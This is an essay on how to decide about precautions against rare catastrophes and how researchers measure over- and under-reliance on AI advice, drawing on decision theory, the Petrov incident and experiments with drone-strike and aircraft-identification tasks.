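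This also helps in judging how much people overpay for insurance. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a typical student would pay up to $255 to remove a 1% chance of losing $10,000, which is $155 more than the expected loss. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would pay up to $105, so concavity accounts for only $5 of the extra $155, and paying $255 to avoid losing a tenth of one's wealth is hard to defend. But someone with the same utility and only $11,000 would pay up to $261, because the loss would take nearly everything they have, so for them $255 is reasonable.

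Concave utility is a poor explanation for caution about small sums. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. If concave utility were the reason, they would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, which hardly anyone would do. So in laboratory gambles for a few cents or dollars, concave utility justifies almost none of the departures from expected value.

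Diminishing marginal utility cannot justify paying nothing for protection against a serious risk, because it makes protection worth more than the expected loss. It is also hard to apply to deaths. Wilkinson argues that a person's hundredth dollar may be worth less to her than her first, but the hundredth life saved seems worth as much as the first.

### Caring about the risk itself

Buchak thinks expected utility theorists treat two different reasons for caution as one. In her example, Alice and Bob both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to describe both of them as valuing the second $50 less than the first, which isn't true of Bob.

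Her best argument is that choosing means to an end involves three judgments. A person must decide how much she values each outcome and how likely each one is, and also how far she will risk something worse for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory leaves the first two to her but imposes a single answer to the third. Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves that to her as well. For a gamble with two outcomes, in which p is the probability of the better one, its value is:

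u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², she is risk averse, because she gives the better outcome less weight than its probability unless it is certain. For the manager, the better outcome is a month without an accident, which has a probability of 19,999 in 20,000. Squaring this gives the accident a weight of almost exactly 1 in 10,000. If he values money linearly, the precaution is then worth $999.98 to him, so paying $1,000 for it nearly breaks even.

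The same function allows the usual answers to Allais's choices. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one 0.990, so he should take the sure million. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.012 and the riskier one 0.020, so he should take the riskier one.

The main drawback is that he may want to avoid free and accurate information. Suppose that before he makes the first choice, someone offers to tell him whether the ticket is among the first 89. If it is, he gets $1 million either way. If it isn't, the risky option has a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, which he now values at 1.65 against 1 for the safe option, so he will switch. Listening therefore amounts to taking the risky option from the start, which he thought was worse, so he would pay a little not to hear. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's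 book on the theory, *Risk and Rationality*, describes her reply that a person who knows he will switch can't choose to listen and then stay with the safe option. He is therefore not passing up a better plan that was open to him. Alternatively, he can settle on a plan at the start and stick to it. The drawback remains awkward for the user of a decision aid, who might have reason to switch off a good forecast.

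### Enormous stakes at tiny probabilities

The cost-loss ratio falls as the possible loss grows, so a large enough loss justifies a precaution at any probability above zero. Philosophers illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging. In Petra Kosonen's version, from the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension. He is almost certainly lying, but if the chance that he can deliver is above zero and there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, he can always promise enough to make paying the better bet. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also asks whether people should make large sacrifices to slightly reduce a tiny chance of an extreme harm.

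Expected utility can still be infinite under a logarithmic utility function. The St Petersburg game pays $2^n if a coin first lands heads on toss n, so its expected payoff is infinite. Logarithmic utility reduces the game's value to $4, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that larger prizes bring the problem back. Utility must have an upper limit to prevent this for every possible set of prizes.

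Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why every way out has a price. A dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks well worth taking. After 50,000 trades, he has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night. He has three ways to respond:

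- He can be reckless and accept that the final ticket is better than the first.
- He can be timid and refuse some trade in the series, even though no increase in the prize would change his mind.
- He can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

The series can also be built from harms, so the puzzle applies to precautions. Ten years of suffering with a probability of 0.999 seems worse than one year for certain, and each later step again trades a slightly lower probability for much more suffering. A reckless person would therefore accept a year of certain suffering to avoid a minuscule chance of a vast amount. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend here, because an extra year of misery does not seem to matter less after many others.

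Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. His best argument is that the alternatives make choices depend on irrelevant facts. If total value has a limit, the importance of saving lives today could depend on how much good there was in ancient Egypt, because past good brings the total closer to that limit. He also distrusts the intuition that tiny chances don't matter, citing evidence that jurors convict as readily on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in a million chance.

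Wilkinson's own example shows why his view is hard to accept. A donor can use $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. On his view, funding the research is better, even though it is practically certain to achieve nothing and the person the donor could have saved will die.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

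Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. His best argument is that in cases like Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up destitute for no good reason.

The difficulty is where to put the threshold. Kosonen lists three proposals. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignored. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton's figure is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he allows it to vary between people.

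Monton's threshold makes no difference to the plant manager. At that probability, a $1,000 precaution would have the better expected value only if it prevented a loss above $2 quintillion, more than ten thousand times the world's annual output. Buffon's threshold could change the manager's decision. If the accident would cost $1 billion and had a probability of 1 in 20,000, the expected loss would be $50,000, but a manager using Buffon's threshold would refuse to spend $1,000 to prevent it.

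With a threshold, whether a risk counts also depends on how a person divides up time. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month has about a 1 in 30,000 chance each day. Under Buffon's threshold, the manager must take the risk seriously if he decides monthly but can always ignore it if he decides daily. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that below the threshold, people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one with the same probability.

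A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes. This fixes the problem of how to divide up outcomes, but Kosonen points out that people who follow it can pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either still leads to fanatical choices or produces circular preferences.

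### One in a million, and the difference an act makes

People often call a precaution a Pascal's mugging when the probability involved is much larger than the mugger's. Ordinary safety work deals with risks of around one in a million. Airliners can keep flying after an engine fails, and pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never face. Householders insure against fires they don't expect, and astronomers track asteroids that will almost certainly miss Earth. Some of this spending may be excessive, but comparing its cost with the probability and size of the loss can show that without a special rule for ignoring one-in-a-million risks.

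These probabilities also have better support than the mugger's. Estimates of engine failure come from long records of flights, while the chance that a stranger has magical powers is a guess that could be too high by any factor. There is also no reason to assume that this chance stays the same when he doubles what he promises.

The relevant probability is the chance that one's own act changes the outcome. Suppose a river has a 50% chance of flooding a town, and a stranger offers to stop it with a charm for $1,000. The offer is still a mugging, even though the flood is likely, because the charm will almost certainly make no difference. The same applies to sensible precautions. If the manager's accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and a $1,000 device would prevent only one such accident in a hundred, buying the device has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the accident. It saves $100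 on average, and an adviser that quoted only the 1 in 1,000 figure would mislead him. The calculation should also include the chance that an act causes the disaster it was meant to prevent.

Judging each act alone can fail when many people contribute to an outcome. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that many defence systems could try to hit, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid strikes, although together they would probably have stopped it. Expected value handles this case better than ignoring chances below a threshold, because it gives every small contribution some weight.

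### Risking everything for a benefit

The manager only decides whether to pay for protection, whereas Häggström considers people who would create a catastrophic risk in order to gain something. In his first example, a taxi driver offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, and refusing also has the higher expected value, since five minutes is worth only about a 1 in 4 million chance of death to someone with 40 years to live.

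Häggström then considers OpenAI's decision about whether to release GPT-5, which was still pending when he wrote in August 2025. If the release had a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected death toll would be 8,000. He thinks this figure should be taken very seriously, but he won't condemn the release on that basis alone, because the figure comes from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. His case rests mainly on the size of the risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages for continued AI development, and on the developers' failure to show that it is smaller.

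The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts more risk. In 2023 he said he would let AI development continue at an extinction risk of up to 2%, a limit he called his "Faust parameter". He argued that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save it from them. This can be a sound expected-value argument if AI would remove more risk than it adds. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release.

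An expected-value calculation also leaves out whether the people affected agreed to the risk. The taxi driver asks his passengers, but the people exposed to a dangerous AI system mostly have no say. Häggström doubts that medical-style informed consent can work for a whole society, since giving everyone a veto would stop nearly every large project, and he argues for democratic consent instead. Someone can accept an adviser's probabilities and its valuation of every outcome, and still object that it recommends risking the lives of people who haven't consented.

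### Which rejections are mistakes

Some departures from advice are errors on any of these theories. One is to accept a greater chance of the same disaster for nothing in return, such as by picking the less effective of two precautions that cost the same. Another is to accept or refuse the same protection depending on whether it is described as preventing a loss or a missed gain. Paying nothing to avoid a 1% chance of a serious loss is also an error, since 1% is a hundred times even Buffon's threshold.

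The manager also makes a mistake if he accepts that the monthly chance of an accident is still 1 in 1,000 but stops paying because nothing has happened for a hundred months. Stopping because those months had lowered his estimate would at least be consistent, but they are weak evidence of a lower risk, since a plant with a 1 in 1,000 monthly risk has about a 90% chance of going a hundred months without an accident.

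Other departures from expected value are defensible. A person can reasonably pay well above the expected loss to protect most of what she owns, or refuse a favourable bet that would eventually ruin her if she kept taking it. She can also reasonably reject a recommendation because she puts a different value on a life or never agreed to the risk. The usual answers to Allais's choices are errors if expected utility is the right standard, but not if Buchak is right. Wilkinson's arguments leave it open whether turning down Pascal's mugger is a mistake, at least when the stakes are moral.

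The manager who spends $1,000 on the precaution when the risk is 1 in 20,000 may or may not be making a mistake. If he owns the plant, has $10.1 million in all and values money logarithmically, the precaution is worth buying at any probability above about 1 in 47,000, so he is right to buy it. If he works for a company that could easily absorb the loss, he overspends by the standard of expected utility, though by Buchak's standard the precaution may be worth roughly its price. An experimenter who knows only that he rejected the advice cannot tell which case applies.

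## What counts as relying too much or too little on advice

Most experiments on decision aids avoid disputes about values by using problems with a known answer, such as whether a painting is Baroque or whether a patient has flu. The advice is then either right or wrong, and the person either follows or rejects it.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
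| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation bias is the usual name for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, follows Mosier and colleagues in defining it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to errors of commission, such as when a doctor changes a correct prescription because of a mistaken alert, and errors of omission, such as when she overlooks a dangerous dose because no alert appeared.

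*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared people who had alert software with people who worked without it. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. The researchers classed most of the missed errors as serious and some as potentially lethal.

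Algorithm aversion means rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgment. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. People who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in the forecaster than people who saw a human make the same mistake. A single rejection can't establish aversion, because even a better adviser is sometimes wrong. Establishing it takes many cases in which the person would have done better by following the advice.

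How common automation bias is depends on whom researchers test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other studies used paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, so some of the apparent bias may just be lack of effort. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests West Point cadets and the general public for automation bias and algorithm aversion.

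### How researchers measure reliance

When the advice is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

(revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an official at Whakaari puts the chance of an eruption at 0.1%, sees a forecast of 2%, and revises her estimate to 0.67%. She has moved 0.57 percentage points out of a possible 1.9, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. Love and colleagues report that studies typically find an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own judgment.

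The same average weight can result from very different behaviour. Soll and Larrick, whose work Love and colleagues summarise, found that weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, so people often ignored the advice or adopted it outright. The difference matters when a decision depends on a threshold. At New Zealand's value of a life, closing the island is worthwhile if the probability is at least 0.84%. If ten officials all give the forecast a weight of 0.3, each estimates 0.67% and none would close the island. If three adopt the forecast and seven ignore it, the average weight is still 0.3, but three would close it.

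The pattern may depend on the task. Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the mix of orange and blue dots on a screen. For most of them, simple averaging best explained how they revised their estimates.

Weight of advice can also understate how much people rely on advice about very small probabilities. An official who starts at 1 in 10,000, reads a forecast of 1 in 100, and moves to 1 in 1,000 has raised her estimate tenfold. Her weight of advice is only 0.09, which makes it look as if she barely listened.

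In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether people respond to advice at all from how much they change their answers when they do. Over 1,100 online workers took part in their experiments, which included identifying cities from photographs and spotting sarcasm. Workers received the same advice, but some thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from people. They changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from the source they expected to be better at the task. Among those who changed their answers, the supposed source made little difference to the size of the change.

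When the advice is a category or a yes or no, researchers often report the switching rate. This is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the adviser's answer. It shows how much someone defers, but not whether they defer in the right cases. Suppose two doctors each disagree with a system 100 times about whether a growth is harmful, and the system is right in 80 of those cases:

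| | Switches when the system is right | Switches when it is wrong | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% |
| Second doctor | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The second doctor would get the same results by switching at random, but the first can sometimes tell good advice from bad. The switching rate doesn't show this difference, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports two separate rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, which is 75% for the first doctor and 70% for the second. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice, which is 50% for the first and 30% for the second. Ten of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used relative AI reliance.

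### Responses to warnings and to silence

Both rates leave out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. This is a serious gap for rare disasters. A plant manager expects no accident on any given day, and on nearly all days the system gives no warning. If an accident happens on one of those days, both were wrong, but neither rate includes the case. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach that would count it as over-reliance, even though the manager might have made the same mistake alone. To find out whether the lack of warnings made him less watchful, researchers need a comparison group without the system, as in the prescribing experiment.

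Researchers also need to measure how people respond to a warning separately from how they respond to no warning, since someone may obey every alarm and still keep checking when there is none. Engineers often call the first response "compliance" and reserve "reliance" for the second. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias in medicine is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

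*Knowing When to Pass* (Elder, Canfield and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with pay that depended on the results. One group had advice from a highly reliable AI, another from a less reliable one, and a third had no advice. The advice improved performance, although participants gave it less weight than it deserved. Participants with the more reliable AI were more likely to follow advice not to bet, but no more likely to follow advice to bet. They became better at telling good bets from bad ones without becoming more or less willing to bet overall.

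The advice helped people mainly by showing them when not to bet. Elder and colleagues link this to the pay scheme, which encouraged risk-taking. People already inclined to bet gain little from advice to bet. The tourist with a boat ticket is similar, since she will probably go ashore unless something stops her. But the experiment didn't involve rare events or catastrophic losses, and people find out immediately when they lose a bet.

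The researchers also tested whether people match probabilities, which means following advice about as often as it is right. If an adviser is right 70% of the time, people who always follow it are right 70% of the time. If they follow a random 70% of its recommendations and do the opposite of the rest, they are right only 58% of the time. Participants' behaviour fitted this pattern only when the less reliable AI advised them to bet. The same habit would be much more harmful with warnings of rare disasters, because almost none of these warnings come true, so people would ignore almost all of them, including most of the true ones.

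### What a warning of a rare disaster means

Suppose that on any given day a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 million accident. Its warning system has a hit rate of 99%, meaning that it gives a warning on 99% of the days when an accident is coming. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, meaning that it also gives a warning on 1% of safe days. Over a million such days:

| | Accident coming | Safe day | Total |
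|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No warning | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings precede an accident, so a warning means a 0.98% chance of disaster. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. If p is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability of a disaster after a warning is:

h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

A warning comes on only 1% of safe days, but safe days outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that 99% of warnings are false alarms. An accident is still about 98 times as likely after a warning as it was before. If there is no warning, the probability falls to about 1 in 990,000.

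Whether the manager should act on a warning depends on what he can do about it. Here are three precautions, each of which would prevent the whole loss if an accident were coming:

| Precaution | Cost | Worth taking from | Without the system | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a valve | $50 | 0.0005% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspect the plant | $2,000 | 0.02% | No | Yes | No |
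| Shut down for a week | $400,000 | 4% | No | No | No |

After a warning, the expected loss is about $98,000. A manager who could inspect the plant for $2,000 makes a bad mistake if he ignores the warning. But if his only option is to shut down for $400,000, he is right to ignore it, at least by the standard of expected value, even though the warning and the probability are the same.

The labels in the four-outcome table fit this situation badly. If a warning counts as "right" advice only when an accident would otherwise have happened, a manager who inspects the plant after every warning is following wrong advice 99% of the time. Researchers would classify nearly all of his inspections as over-reliance, although each was worth the money. A manager who never inspects would be correct on 99.99% of days, compared with 99% for the one who follows the system. But over a million days, never inspecting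 costs $1 billion in accidents, while following the system costs about $30 million, including the one accident it misses.

### Misreading a stated accuracy

People often mistake a system's hit rate for the probability that its warning is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers (its hit rate) and clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Even doctors often answer 80%. This mistake is called base rate neglect because it ignores how rare the disease is. A plant manager who made the same mistake with a system that detects 99% of impending accidents would read a warning as a 99% chance of an accident and shut down the plant.

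A single accuracy figure is even less informative. The plant's system is right on 99% of days, but a broken system that never gives a warning would be right on 99.99% of them. A manager who compared the two by accuracy alone would therefore choose the broken system.

Accuracy figures can be useful when events are common. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), people read game show transcripts and tried to spot lies with an AI's help. When they used a poor AI without being told how good it was, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered when they were told. Lies are common in the game, so an AI that never flagged one would soon look useless.

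Someone who understands an accuracy figure may still give it the wrong weight. If people treat an adviser's chance of being right like the chance of winning a gamble, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains imply that they would choose as if 99% were about 91%, and 90% about 71%. They would then underrate good advisers even if they took the base rate into account. But these estimates come from choices between sums of money, and people may respond differently to figures about an adviser.

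An AI that predicts rare events too often can worsen people's neglect of base rates. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases, so it predicted this rare disease too often. People were worse at judging when to rely on this version, and its skew and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. With the version trained on balanced data, their reliance became more appropriate over time. The sample was small and no one's health was at stake, but a warning system for rare disasters could easily have the same skew, because developers often add extra examples of rare events to the training data.

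### Stanislav Petrov and the missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet satellite early-warning centre near Moscow reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, and no missiles came. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed.

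Petrov later described "a funny feeling in my gut", but he also gave reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The warning system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had found nothing, although this was weak evidence in the first minutes because radar couldn't detect missiles below the horizon.

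Bayes' rule shows why the number of missiles mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and that the satellites had the same hit and false-alarm rates as the plant's system. The alarm alone would then raise the chance of an attack to about 1%. If only one real attack in a hundred would start with so few missiles, while almost every false alarm would look like this one, the chance falls back to about 1 in 10,000. The four later launch warnings added less evidence than they seemed to, because they came from the same system and could have had the same cause as the first.

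Acting on the warning would also have done far more harm than it does for the plant manager, who loses only $2,000 if he inspects the plant after a false warning. Soviet strategy called for an immediate nuclear counter-attack, which would have killed millions of people if the warning was false and would not have stopped the incoming missiles if it was true. If acting does more harm than it prevents, the cost-loss ratio is above 1, and acting isn't justified at any probability. A Soviet planner might have replied that the threat of retaliation deterred an attack, and that a late report could have made retaliation impossible.

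Petrov only had to decide what to tell his superiors, and they might have doubted the warning too. It is therefore uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war, though his report removed one way that a war could have started.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Petrov's reasons for dismissing the missile alarm in 1983 are better evidence of good judgment than the fact that no missiles arrived. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would have got the same result that night. If another officer had reasoned the same way from the same evidence, but the missiles were real, his decision would have been just as good, although few people would have praised it. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) calls Petrov an unsung hero of the Cold War. In a 2004 interview that Russia Matters quotes, he said more modestly that he "was in the right place at the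 right moment".

When disasters are rare, a bad policy can look good for decades. A manager who ignores 100 of the plant's warnings has a 37% chance of having no accident on any of those days. If the system gives one reading a day, 100 warnings take about 27 years. By then, he may have saved $200,000 in inspections, and every warning he ignored may have been a false alarm.

Experiments have the same difficulty. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants. If each participant made 30 decisions about a 1 in 10,000 hazard, a study of that size would average less than one disaster. Researchers therefore tend to use tasks in which errors are common. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, the advice was wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

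In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose judging reliance by expected payoff rather than by whether each recommendation turned out to be right. They define the appropriate level of reliance as the share of disagreements with the AI in which a rational person with the same information would follow its recommendation. People over-rely if they follow it more often than that and under-rely if they follow it less often.

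They argue that the usual definition can mislead researchers. Suppose a woman disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 80 of them, but she can't tell which. If she follows it on 90 chosen at random, she will accept wrong advice about 18 times and reject right advice about 8 times. Most of these 26 errors look like over-reliance, so a researcher might urge her to be more sceptical. But she would make only 20 errors if she always followed the AI, so she is relying on it too little.

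Guo and colleagues distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. A person with reliance loss may only need to know how often the AI is right, while one with discrimination loss needs help judging individual recommendations.

Expected payoff also shows how much each error matters. If the manager skips a $2,000 inspection after a warning, he loses about $96,000 on average. If he inspects the plant without a warning, he wastes about $1,990. Counting errors would weight the two equally, even though the first costs about 48 times as much.

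To use this method, the researcher still has to know what the person values. A manager who shuts down the plant for $400,000 after a warning relies too much on the advice if the goal is to minimise average losses. But for an owner with $10.1 million and logarithmic utility, the shutdown is worth the cost once the probability of a catastrophe reaches about 0.88%, so he is right to follow the warning at 0.98%. Guo and colleagues point out that a decision rule may look poor only because the researcher assumed the wrong payoffs.

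## Experiments on advice to take harmful or irreversible action

In several experiments, people receive advice, presented as coming from a machine, on decisions that couldn't be undone in real life, such as whom to shoot or whether to start a war. The losses are grave, but only in the story that participants read, and the experiments hardly ever involve rare events.

### A robot that disagreed at random

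In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators. On each of twelve missions, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a mark for enemy fighters and four a mark for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall the mark and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

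The robot couldn't process images. It agreed with the participant on half of the missions and disagreed on the other half, regardless of who was right. It introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant, who never learned during the task whether an answer was correct. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that any enemies who survived would go on to kill civilians, so that never firing wouldn't seem like a safe choice.

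In the first experiment, 135 students met a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. In the second, 423 people took part online.

| | Students | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
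| Answer correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When a robot disagrees at random with someone who is right 72% of the time, the robot is wrong in about 72% of the disagreements. The students would have done better to ignore it, and the online group did worse than chance. The robot disagreed on only half of the missions, so accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

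The robot's appearance made little difference. The students followed the projection as readily as the physical robot. Online, a humanoid that talked and gestured changed people's answers in 67.9% of disagreements, compared with 65.1% for a machine with cameras that gave its verdicts as text. The robot's perceived intelligence mattered more. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 on average, and their own 2.85.

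Changing an answer can be sensible for someone who believes the robot is usually right. Suppose a woman is 55% sure that a building holds enemies, and thinks the robot is right 70% of the time. If it disagrees, she should lower her estimate to 34%. Her reasoning is sound, but her only evidence for the 70% is the robot's own claim that it can analyse such pictures. The experiment therefore measures how much skill people attribute to an adviser with no track record.

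Participants who kept their answer despite a disagreement became 8 to 9 points less confident on a 0-to-100 scale. Students who reversed life-or-death decisions to agree with the robot were no more confident afterward, averaging 48 compared with 49 before.

Agreement was as random as disagreement, but it raised confidence by 16 points. This did no harm in a task with two answers and equally bad errors. If killing civilians is nine times as bad as letting enemies escape, however, an operator should fire only when she is more than 90% sure that the targets are enemies. Random agreement that raises her confidence from 80% to 96% would lead her to fire when she should hold back. Experiments that count only changed answers would not detect this, because she thought the targets were enemies both before and after the advice.

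Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than from "enemies" to "civilians". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to persuade when the advice is to cause harm than when it is to avoid it. If that holds outside the laboratory, it offers some protection against wrong advice to attack. However, participants still followed the robot in most disagreements overall.

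Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, reports even more deference, on weaker evidence. Participants imagined a police officer with one minute to find and shoot a terrorist among six people, knowing only how many Facebook friends each had and how often they posted. An AI picked person C, who was average on both counts. Online, almost nobody chose C without the AI's hint, while 35% did with it. In a laboratory version with no comparison group, over 85% of 55 participants agreed with a robot that chose C. Facebook habits reveal almost nothing about who is a terrorist, so C was about as likely as anyone else to be the terrorist and participants lost nothing by copying the AI, though Klichowski calls the choice absurd.

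### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, a decision some of them may face for real. On most trials, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

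The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024. They found that automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

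On the five easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is hard to accept because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The number of trials in the calculation also matches the number of all easy trials with AI advice, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which people already had the right answer and kept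 it. If so, it shows little about aversion in either group.

The gap between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Cadets may have deferred less because they were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill.

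The three years between the samples are a bigger problem, because people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed as chatbots became familiar. The paper correctly argues that identifying an aircraft from its shape takes the same skill in 2022 as in 2025, but that doesn't rule out a change in trust. The public agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets disagreed by 7. Military training might explain the difference, but so might three more years of watching AI make mistakes. The cadets were also mostly men at an American academy, while the public sample was more than half women and spanned nine countries.

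Comparisons within each group avoid this problem. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still being tested. The public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so their participants may have deferred to the robot partly because they would defer to any second opinion.

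The cadets received a little course credit for finishing the survey, regardless of their answers, and nobody had to decide whether to fire.

The paper uses a real case to show that rejecting advice can be as deadly as following it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead. Always trusting the officer over the computer would have worked for Petrov, who was right to overrule a machine, but not on the *Vincennes*. Making officers more sceptical of AI would therefore prevent some wrongful attacks but could cause others.

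### An AI that recommends a first strike

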